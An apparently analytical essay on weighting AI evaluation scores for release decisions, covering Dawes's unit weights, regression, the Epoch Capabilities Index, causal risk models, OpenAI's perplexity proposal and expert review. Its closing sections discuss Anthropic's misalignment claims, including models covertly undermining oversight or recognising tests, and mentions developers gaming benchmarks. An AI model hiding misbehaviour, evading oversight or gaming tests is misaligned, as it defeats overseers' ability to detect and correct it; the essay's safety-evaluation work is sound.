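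Learning weights by regression takes a lot of data by the standards of AI releases. Dawes's rule is that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor before its weights do better than unit weights on new cases. A developer with five tests would therefore need 75 to 100 past models with known outcomes. A later paper by Dana and Dawes, quoted in Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), advises against regression weights unless there are more than 100 cases per predictor, which here means over 500 models, or the error is unusually small. Both figures are rough guides, since regression comfortably won the psychiatric comparison with 78 cases per predictor.

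Some researchers think Dawes and Wainer overstated their case. In *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, Newman (1977) ran simulations with known true weights. Unit weights did best only when the sample was smaller than about 50 and the true weights were all positive and fairly similar. Newman concluded that unit weights are rarely appropriate and preferred ridge regression, which limits the extreme weights that ordinary regression can produce. These results are a good reason to estimate weights when outcome data exist, but ridge regression needs such data too.

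### Adding up tests when nobody can measure the outcome

Regression is impossible without outcomes to fit. Dawes gives the example of an admissions committee that wants to select students who will eventually achieve "professional self-actualization". No good measure of this exists, and even if one did, the committee would have to wait at least 20 years after its students graduated to use it. But the committee can reasonably assume that intelligence and past accomplishments help, so it can standardise its measures of them and add them up. Wainer agrees that equal weights work without a usable measure of the outcome.

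The most important argument for fixed weights in release decisions is that a developer can set them without waiting for enough catastrophes to learn how much a troubleshooting test should count relative to a design test. The developer already knows that a model that is better at either is more dangerous, other things being equal. Dawes's argument implies that this knowledge is enough to build a useful score.

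Dawes and Wainer show that an equally weighted sum will usually predict the outcome almost as well as the best possible weighted sum of the same tests, but they cannot show that the best sum predicts it well. That depends on r, the tests' correlation with the outcome, which nobody can calculate without measuring the outcome. If laboratory quizzes barely predict real attacks, a total of five quizzes will barely predict them either. Expert reviewers face the same uncertainty, but they can discount a test they have come to distrust.

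Critics told Dawes that grades and diagnoses are short-term outcomes and that formulas might do worse at predicting important long-term ones. Dawes replied that this was possible but that nobody had given a reason to expect it or produced an example in 25 years. Putting the burden of proof on the critics seems fair for predictions about students. Dawes's reply is less persuasive for catastrophic misuse, where the lack of counterexamples is partly due to a lack of cases.

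Another of Dawes's replies applies poorly to release decisions. Remus and Jenicke objected that a correlation ignores how serious different mistakes are. Dawes answered that most social choices involve picking the best from a set, as when a school fills a fixed number of places, and that such choices need only a good ranking. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no fixed number of places to fill, so it needs a cut-off as well as a ranking. The five studies don't help to set that cut-off.

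### The Denver bullet

Dawes's main example of fixed weights in public policy is a dispute over ammunition. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides recruited ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets.

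Hammond and Adelman separated the choice of criteria from the rating of bullets. The policymakers they asked said that stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders mattered. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each criterion without deciding which was best overall. The policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The bullet chosen this way had more stopping power than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure people. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

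The case is good evidence for dividing the work this way. A developer could likewise ask biologists to rate what a model can do and let someone with public authority decide how much each ability matters. But the case does not show that weights are unimportant. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet and that any weighting rule would have chosen one of those eight, but the weights determined which of them was chosen.

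McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, used the same data to argue against equal weights. McClelland argues that in hard decisions, options that do well on one quality usually do badly on another. The qualities are then negatively correlated, and the flat maximum disappears. In Denver, the correlation between stopping power (X) and the ability to avoid serious injury (Y) was −0.98. At that correlation, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of −0.83, so two people with these weights would rank the bullets in nearly opposite orders.

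For AI models, how much this criticism matters depends on which measures the developer adds up. Scores on dangerous-capability tests within one area should mostly rise together, so equal weights are fairly safe there. Safeguard measures can conflict, because refusing more harmful requests can mean blocking more benign ones, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. A developer that put both measures into one sum would be making the kind of trade-off McClelland describes, and the weights would matter a great deal.

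### Fixed rules for AI models

Unit weights are already common within individual tests. When OpenAI reports the percentage of troubleshooting questions that a model answered correctly, it counts every question equally. Wainer quotes a colleague as saying that test makers have weighted questions equally since the Army Alpha, the US Army's intelligence test of the First World War, and that attempts to weight them differently have brought little improvement. The dispute in AI safety is about whether to add up the scores of different tests with equal weights too.

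*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the testing firm Irregular (also known as Pattern Labs), reduces a model's results on tests of a skill to a single number. Irregular sorts the tests by difficulty, runs each several times and calculates the model's success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a threshold chosen beforehand, such as 10%. With that threshold, a model that succeeded 90% of the time at level 1, 40% at level 2, 15% at level 3 and 3% at level 4 would have a capability level between 3 and 4. Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses detail but thinks decision-makers often need one.

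Irregular treats a model as posing a particular threat if the model meets any one of several sets of minimum requirements, each enough to carry out the attack. It does not add different skills together, so a model that can only write deceptive emails does not count as an autonomous hacker, however good its emails are. The method covers capabilities and leaves out tests of safeguards.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft template for developers behind the leading companies, has a stricter fixed rule. It lists benchmarks in general knowledge, biology, hacking and AI research, and a model that scores at or above the cut-off on any one of them needs more intensive testing and possibly stronger safeguards. METR leaves the cut-offs blank for each developer to fill in, but says they should be well below the scores of human experts. METR warns that a later template it published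 (2025) is not necessarily its idea of a perfect framework.

Rules like these remain uncommon among the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that their frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. A threshold is also of little use unless the developer states how it will respond to a breach. The institute's earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits xAI with quantitative thresholds but criticises the company for not explaining what it would do after a breach.

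The rules from Irregular and METR are fixed in advance, but neither is a weighted sum across different skills. Nobody appears to have proposed unit weights by name for deciding whether to release an AI model. The case for using them extends Dawes's argument, which was about students, patients and bullets, to AI release decisions.

### Scoring model A and model B

Equal weights give model A an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.0 and model B an average of (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 4)/5 = 0.8, so model A ranks as more dangerous. With a cut-off of 0.9, the developer would hold back A and release B.

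A supporter of equal weights could defend this result, because averaging limits how far one faulty test can move the decision. If B's true result in the trial were 1 rather than 4, its average would be only 0.2. Model A would still average 0.8 if the developer replaced one worthless result out of its five with a zero.

But a small change in the weights can reverse the ranking. Suppose the developer gives the trial 30% of the weight and each other test 17.5%. Model A still scores 1.0, but model B now scores 1.2 and ranks as the more dangerous. Yet across a large group of models, totals under these weights and under equal weights would have a correlation of 0.97 even if the five tests were unrelated. The flat maximum describes averages over many cases, so it gives a developer little assurance that a decision about one model is right.

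The trial also comes closest to the harm in question, which is a good reason to give it more weight. Suppose its correlation with harm is 0.6, each of the other four tests has a correlation of 0.3 with harm, and all five have correlations of 0.5 with one another. The equally weighted sum then has a correlation of only 0.46 with harm, which is worse than using the trial alone. But fixed weights do not have to be equal. If the developer decided beforehand to count the trial four times as much as each other test, the correlation would be 0.56, close to that of the trial alone. B would then score 2.0 and A would score 1.0. Without outcome data, the developer would have to rely on experts to justify choosing four rather than two or ten.

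### Redundant tests and missing tests

If two tests measure the same skill, a sum counts that skill twice. This happened in Denver, where the ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost interchangeable. Hammond and Adelman gave all three qualities equal weight, so they in effect counted harm twice as much as stopping power.

The average effect of counting overlapping tests separately can be calculated from the covariances. Suppose four of five tests are perfect duplicates, the fifth is unrelated to them, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome. The sum of all five then has a correlation of 0.36 with the outcome. Averaging the four duplicates before adding the fifth raises this to 0.42, so the loss from counting them separately is noticeable but not ruinous.

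Redundancy can reverse the result for a particular model. If a developer decides that the first four tests in the example all measure general scientific skill, it can average them into one score and give that score the same weight as the trial. Model A still gets 1.0, but model B now gets (0 + 4)/2 = 2.0. The developer used equal weights both times but reached opposite conclusions because it changed what it counted as a separate test.

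The developer therefore sets weights when it chooses tests. Leaving a test out gives it a weight of zero. Adding five more knowledge quizzes on which B gets ordinary scores lowers B's average from 0.8 to 0.4, although B is as dangerous as before. Following Wainer's advice to discard any test whose direction is unclear also gives that test a weight of zero, and could remove one that matters.

Dawes's argument for fixed weights still relies on judgement, since experts choose the measurements in every version of it, but they exercise that judgement earlier. A developer can group its tests by skill, fix the groups and their weights, and publish them before it sees any results for the new model. An outsider who thinks the novice trial deserves half the weight can then recalculate the score and see whether the decision would change.

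## The case for learned weights

Learned weights let a developer use data to decide how much each test should count. Equal weights ignore differences in how informative the tests are. In the earlier calculation, the novice trial alone predicted harm better than an equally weighted sum of all five tests.

Real tests differ in this way. An equally weighted average of OpenAI's four tests for the High threshold in biology would give half the weight to the two that OpenAI suspects are saturated. In Dawes's own comparisons, regression beat equal weights by a large margin on the psychiatric diagnoses, where there were plenty of patients to estimate the weights from.

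A developer can learn weights from known outcomes, from experts' past decisions, from how scores vary between AI models, or from a model of how harm occurs. The weights mean something different in each case, and some have little to do with danger.

### Regression on a measured outcome

Regression needs past models with both test scores and a known outcome. Let y be the outcome and x₁ to xₘ the standardised scores. Regression finds the weights that make the average of this squared error as small as possible:

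(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − … − wₘxₘ)²

Each weight is the expected difference in the outcome between two models that score one standard deviation apart on that test and the same on all the others. A test can therefore predict harm quite well on its own and still get no weight. Suppose again that the trial correlates 0.6 with harm, the other four tests each correlate 0.3 with harm, and all five correlate 0.5 with one another. Regression gives the trial a weight of 0.6 and each of the others exactly zero, because they add nothing to the prediction once the trial result is known. Equal weights cannot discount overlapping tests in this way.

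Dawes wanted so many cases per predictor because small changes in the correlations produce large changes in the weights. If the other four tests had correlations of 0.25 with harm, their weights would be slightly negative, and a model would look safer for answering more knowledge questions correctly. At 0.41, each would get about a sixth of the trial's weight. With 100 past models, a correlation of that size has a standard error of about 0.08. If all four estimates were off by that much in the same direction, the trial's estimated weight could be anywhere from 3 to 28 times that of each other test.

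The choice of which outcome to predict matters as much as the number of cases. A developer could learn which cheap tests predict success in novice trials. The resulting weights would help it decide when to pay for a trial, but would be of little use for predicting catastrophe. Whether anyone has outcome data on severe harm is a separate question.

### Between regression and equal weights

Ridge regression, which Newman preferred, adds a penalty for large weights, λ(w₁² + … + wₘ²), to the average squared error. The developer chooses λ, usually by cross-validation. A larger λ gives smaller weights.

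As λ grows, however, ridge regression makes the weights proportional to each test's own correlation with the outcome, not equal. To move the weights towards equality, the developer has to replace the ridge penalty with λ times the sum of the weights' squared distances from their average. Lichtenberg and Şimşek proposed a method of this kind in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris* (2019). They found that it beat ridge regression across a wide range of problems when people knew in advance whether a high value on each measurement was good or bad. Using unit weights also requires this knowledge.

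The table applies both penalties to the example.

| λ | Ridge: each of four tests | Ridge: trial | Towards equality: each of four tests | Towards equality: trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Very large | Near 0 | Near 0, but twice as large | 0.12 | 0.12 |

This seems the most sensible way to use a small amount of outcome data. A developer with no outcomes would use equal weights. As outcomes accumulate, cross-validation should usually favour a smaller λ, which lets the weights move away from equality. The developer could also start from unequal weights that experts chose beforehand and penalise departures from those.

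### Learning from experts' past decisions

A developer that lacks data on outcomes may still have records of what its experts decided. It could replace the experts with a model fitted to those records, a method that Dawes calls bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name). Henry Wallace, later the US vice-president, suggested something similar in 1923 to work out what corn judges had in mind.

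Suppose a safety panel rates four models for danger using two standardised scores, one from a quiz and one from a novice trial. It gives a 2 to a model that scores 0 on both, a 3 to one that scores 2 on the quiz alone, a 6 to one that scores 2 on the trial alone, and a 7 to one that scores 2 on both. The formula 2 + 0.5 × quiz + 2 × trial reproduces all four ratings. The panel has in effect weighted the trial four times as heavily as the quiz, whether or not its members would describe it that way. Real ratings would contain inconsistencies, which regression would average out.

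This averaging usually helps. Models of the judges beat 26 of the 29 psychologists who predicted psychiatric diagnoses, and all the Illinois students who predicted grades. The one published exception Dawes knew of was a study by Libby, who asked 43 loan officers to pick out the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, and the models of the officers 72%. But Goldberg noticed that many of the financial ratios had very skewed distributions. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat their officers. Scores on AI tests often cluster near 0% or 100%, so a developer fitting such a model should probably rescale them too.

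Libby's study also showed that elaborate weighting can do worse than a single measure. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, more than the officers, the models of the officers, or a regression on the true outcomes.

Weights learned from a panel's judgments reflect how the panel used its tests, including any consistent mistakes, so they are unlikely to reveal that the experts have been overrating a test. Their advantage over the panel comes mainly from consistency, since random weights did about as well in Dawes's comparisons.

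Weights are also hard to learn from release decisions because a developer makes few threshold decisions a year and keeps changing its tests. Some decisions also rest on evidence outside the scores, as when Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had too few new ideas to replace rare experts. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and a formula fitted to such decisions would mix the company's caution with its beliefs about danger.

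A developer could make up for the shortage of decisions by asking its experts to rate a hundred invented models with varied scores. Including some with very uneven scores, like model B, would show whether a weighted sum fits the experts' judgements.

### Weights from the scores alone

Developers have far more test scores than outcomes or recorded decisions, so one option is to learn the weights from the scores alone. Principal components analysis takes a table with a row for each past model and a column for each test, and finds the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. The resulting weights are the leading eigenvector of the correlation matrix. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, the weights are equal.

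The weights are very unequal when some tests overlap more than others. Suppose the four tests other than the trial have correlations of 0.8 with one another and 0.2 with the trial. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.23 for each of the four and 0.075 for the trial. The weighted sum captures 69% of the variation in all five tests, so it summarizes the scores well. But it gives model A 1.0 and model B 0.3, which makes B look even safer than it does under equal weights.

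Learning the weights with principal components analysis makes the problem of duplicate tests worse here, although learned weights were supposed to fix it. The four overlapping tests get 80% of the total weight under equal weights and over 92% under principal components. Principal components analysis gives more weight to a test that repeats what others measure, while regression gives it less.

Factor analysis goes further in the same direction. It assumes that each score depends partly on a hidden ability that the tests share and partly on something specific to that test. A test's loading, l, is its correlation with the hidden ability, and the best estimate of that ability weights each test in proportion to l / (1 − l²). In the example, the loadings are 0.89 for the four similar tests and 0.22 for the trial, so the trial gets about 1% of the weight and model B scores 0.05. If the trial measures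 practical help to novices and the other tests do not, the developer has treated the most relevant evidence as noise. The developer could add a second hidden factor for the trial, but someone would then have to decide how much each factor matters for danger, which cannot be determined from the scores.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory, which test designers developed for examinations, simultaneously estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people answering them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the idea to AI models in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, with nearly 40 benchmarks in place of exam questions. Its index rates a model as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Because these ratings depend on each other, a computer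 estimates them together by finding the values that best fit all the scores.

The expected score of a model with capability C, on a benchmark with difficulty D and steepness a, is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the steepness, a, is 1 and the model is one unit above the difficulty, it should score 73%. The steepness works rather like a weight, because a result on a steep benchmark gives a more precise estimate of a model's capability than the same result on a flat one.

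The formula can be used to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model X scores 90% on an old benchmark, model Y scores 60% on a new one, and model Z has taken both, scoring 50% on the old and 10% on the new. If both benchmarks have a steepness of 1, X is 2.2 units above Z. The new benchmark's difficulty is also 2.2 units above Z, and Y is 0.4 above that, so Y is 2.6 units above Z and more capable than X. Epoch AI needs to link benchmarks this way because they tend to saturate within one to three years.

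The units are arbitrary because Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a model with 150 points is not 15% more capable than one with 130. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. The record in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best.

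Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks before it scores a model. It runs some tests itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, which makes it harder for developers to report only their best results. But developers can still optimise their models for particular benchmarks, and there is some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

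Anthropic used a version of the index in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview to track how capabilities change over time, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on these evaluations. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, explains that this version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Such an index is well suited to tracking overall progress, and here Anthropic needs to measure general capability because its threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate.

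### General capability and danger

For most other thresholds, general capability is only part of what matters. Methods based on scores alone give the most weight to whatever varies most between models, which is usually general capability. A developer that applies such a method to a set of safety tests may get a precise measure of how advanced each model is and mistake it for a measure of danger.

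Ren, Basart and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many tests researchers had presented as safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. They measured capability by running a principal components analysis on the scores of dozens of language models on general benchmarks and taking the first component, which captured roughly three-quarters of the variation. The highly correlated tests included some of ethical knowledge and truthfulness. A developer could improve its results on those simply by training a more capable model, and then present this as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". Other tests, such as some measures of bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), had low or negative correlations. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more.

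The models in that study are now old, but the finding influenced how researchers design tests. Several of the same researchers helped create MASK, the honesty test in xAI's release limits, which measures honesty separately from accuracy. In results published in 2025, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. An index built mainly from accuracy scores would have hidden this lack of improvement in honesty. Adding MASK would not have helped much, because a test that correlates weakly with the rest gets little weight.

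General measures can still be useful. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of predicting how well models would perform as agents. Some of these methods first forecast the main component of benchmark scores, then used it to predict the particular skill. A developer could use a general score in the same way, as an early sign that a new model may do well on dangerous-capability tests it has not yet taken. It would be a mistake to let the general score outweigh the results of those tests once they are available.

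### Causal models of harm

A causal risk model starts from the harm and works backwards. Its builders list the steps that lead to it, estimate how likely each one is, and then estimate how an AI model changes those probabilities. The expected yearly damage from one type of cyberattack might be

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and each success causes $5 million in damage. To succeed, an attacker has to find a target, break in and move through the network, with chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. The chance of success is then 0.02, and the expected damage is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the chance of breaking in to 0.4, the expected damage doubles. If attackers almost never got past the last step, the same improvement would add little damage. The weight of a break-in test therefore depends on the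 other steps, which reflects how attacks work better than a simple sum does.

Some causal models are Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each one. These networks offer a principled way to handle duplicate tests. Suppose an expert thinks an AI model has a 20% chance of having some dangerous skill. Models with the skill pass a certain quiz 90% of the time, and models without it pass 20% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the skill rises to 53%. Passing a second quiz with the same pass rates, but whose errors are independent of the first, raises it to 84%. If the second quiz only repeats the first, the probability stays at 53%.

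SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has applied causal modelling to cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine risk models. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they cause.

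Two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, link the nine models to evaluations. Human experts estimated what a given benchmark score would mean for the quantities in the models, using a Delphi process, in which participants revise their estimates after seeing those of the others. Language models acting as experts also made estimates. The researchers then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range of possible results. They found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and widened the choice of targets, though the reasons differed between the nine models.

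These weights are the easiest to interpret, because they express a test result as a change in expected harm. A developer can compare that harm with a limit, or with the cost of a safeguard. But nobody has measured most of the numbers. The Monte Carlo range shows how uncertain the experts are about their inputs, and it will be too narrow if they all make the same mistake or leave out an important type of attack. Ziosi and colleagues observe that such methods are well established in fields such as nuclear power but have been used comparatively little in frontier AI. For now, a causal model is probably best treated as expert judgement that outsiders can inspect piece by piece.

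### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a general measure that uses no benchmarks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 in natural logarithms.

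Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, so measuring prediction can give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He does not specify how much weight perplexity should have relative to the other measurements.

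OpenAI returned to the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. An analysis of that post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), points out that the post does not specify the first cut-off or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and agreeing that perplexity, or pretraining loss, is an excellent research tool. But perplexity measures a model after it has learned to predict text in pretraining and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from the reply that show how much this measure leaves out. The index scores among those figures come from Anthropic's version of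 the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart on the index, which is about a year's progress at the recent rate. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but is well behind o3 on the index. Anthropic also warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger. It would rather combine measures of overall capability, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

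Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that only the shapes of the two companies' published curves are comparable, because the companies also use different data. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that even on the same data, lower perplexity does not guarantee a more accurate model, because perplexity also depends on how confident the model is.

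Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used regression to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. He predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their release dates and their log-perplexity, adjusted for how each model divides text. The formula explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of 13.3 points a year for such models. If this also held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

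Ivanov's estimate is useful because it shows how to learn the weight of perplexity from data. But it has fewer than ten models per predictor, and the 95% interval for the yearly rise is wide, from 4.8 to 9.0 points. It also predicts general capability rather than harm. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) supports using perplexity despite these problems, but notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have given little warning of the progress in those years. Together with other measures, perplexity seems a reasonable trigger for closer scrutiny, especially of dangers that no existing test covers.

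### Model A and model B with learned weights

Suppose a developer has learned weights of 0.1 for each of the first four tests and 0.6 for the novice trial. The scores are now

Model A: 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0

Model B: 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.4

This is the opposite of the order under equal weights. With the same cut-off of 0.9, the developer would now hold back both models. With a cut-off of 2, it would release A and hold back B.

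Regression would give weights in these proportions if the trial had a correlation of 0.60 with harm, each other test had a correlation of 0.41, and all five had correlations of 0.5 with one another. The trial would get six times the weight of each other test with a correlation only about 1.5 times as high, because much of what the other tests measure overlaps. If the five tests were unrelated, its correlation would have to be six times as high. A developer that wants to defend the 0.6 therefore needs outcome data showing how strongly each test correlates with harm and with the other tests, from enough cases for the weights to hold up in cross-validation.

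It also needs evidence that the trial gives reliable results. If chance caused half of the variation in trial results, which is plausible for a small trial, the trial's correlations with harm and with the other tests would fall by about 30%. The best weight for the trial would then be about 0.31 instead of 0.6, and a result of 4 would give model B a score of 1.25. Repeating the trial with more novices would therefore do more to justify a large weight than further argument about the weight.

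Evidence from the other sources would support a weaker claim. If experts had consistently counted the trial six times as much as each other test, the 0.6 weight would accurately represent their priorities, but the experts could still be wrong. A causal model could justify the weight if it showed that expected harm depends mostly on whether novices succeed, and if its probabilities were sound. A principal components analysis could not justify the weight, even if it produced the same number.

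The developer can settle the ranking without knowing the exact weight. If the trial has a weight of t and the other tests share the rest, model A always scores 1 and model B scores 4t, so B ranks as more dangerous if t is above 0.25. It is much easier to justify a weight above 0.25 than a weight of exactly 0.6, although the developer would still need a better estimate of t to compare B's score with a cut-off.

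## The case for expert review of all the evidence

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started the modern debate over formulas and experts in the 1950s, mostly sided with formulas. But he also gave the best-known example of when to ignore one. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then says he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would keep the 90% estimate. Regression could not have estimated a weight for broken legs, because almost nobody in the data had a broken leg.

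Supporters of expert review expect facts like this to turn up often before AI releases. A formula can use only the measurements its designers chose, and much of the important evidence about a frontier model appears after that choice.

### Evidence that arrives late

Tests can become outdated within months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test gave only a lower limit on its ability. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Nobody could have given the new test a weight a year earlier. Similarly, Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident in its estimate of how much AI speeds up its research because its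 most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

Even with fixed weights, someone has to judge whether a new test measures the same thing as the one it replaces before giving it the same weight.

Models also change in kind, so weights that suit question-answering models may be wrong for agents that work alone for hours. Even models that one developer builds at about the same time can have different strengths. Anthropic described Model 2, which it used only internally, as slightly more capable than Claude Mythos 5 overall but weaker in some areas.

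Scores leave out some evidence. During the new V8 test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. A success rate would not distinguish that run from an ordinary success, but an expert reading the transcript would notice the difference immediately.

Incidents outside the planned tests can also affect a risk estimate. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

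Meehl's example makes the expert's job look easier than it usually is. Anyone can verify a broken leg, and it will almost certainly keep the professor at home. Experts have a much harder time judging how far an incident should change an estimate of catastrophic risk. Anthropic moved its rating by one step, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it should have left the rating alone or moved it by two. Reviewers may also see a decisive exception where there is none, so the case for expert review depends partly on how accurate experts are in practice.

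### Anthropic's eight claims

Expert reviewers can break an overall judgement into specific claims. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its judgement into eight numbered claims. It addresses the risk that a misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with the organisation's work or decisions.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
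|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities (they can deliberately undermine oversight) | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| 5 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from the known and context-dependent kinds | Likely |
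| 6 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from the pervasive kind | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Anthropic's analysis of the routes to harm | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

The argument has roughly the form of a sum. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is

chance that it exists × harm if it does × chance that mitigation fails

and the total adds up the kinds. Anthropic has already seen examples of known misalignment, so its argument there depends on the harm being small (Claim 2) and on mitigation (Claim 5). It is less confident of mitigating the pervasive kind, so it relies more on that kind being very unlikely to exist (Claim 3).

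Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately training models to misbehave, how it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. It concludes from two of these that severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". It concludes from all four together that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

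That step is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start at 1 to 1 and each line divides them by three. Four independent lines would reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four depended on a single assumption, they might be worth no more than one line, which would leave a probability of 25%. Claim 1 is such an assumption, because a lack of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if models cannot hide it. Expert review can therefore double-count evidence, which is also a risk when adding up test results.

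Anthropic then lists four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Their capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Anthropic follows these with an overall assessment and a review of the argument by Claude. Claude may catch errors, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

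Writing out the steps of an argument lets an outsider accept the conclusion but reject part of the reasoning. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

### How likely claims combine

When probabilities are given in words, readers can miss how uncertainty builds up across claims. If an argument needs six independent claims to be true and each is 90% likely, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A reader who saw each claim described as "very likely" would probably expect better odds. For the whole argument to be 90% likely, each claim would have to be about 98.3% likely.

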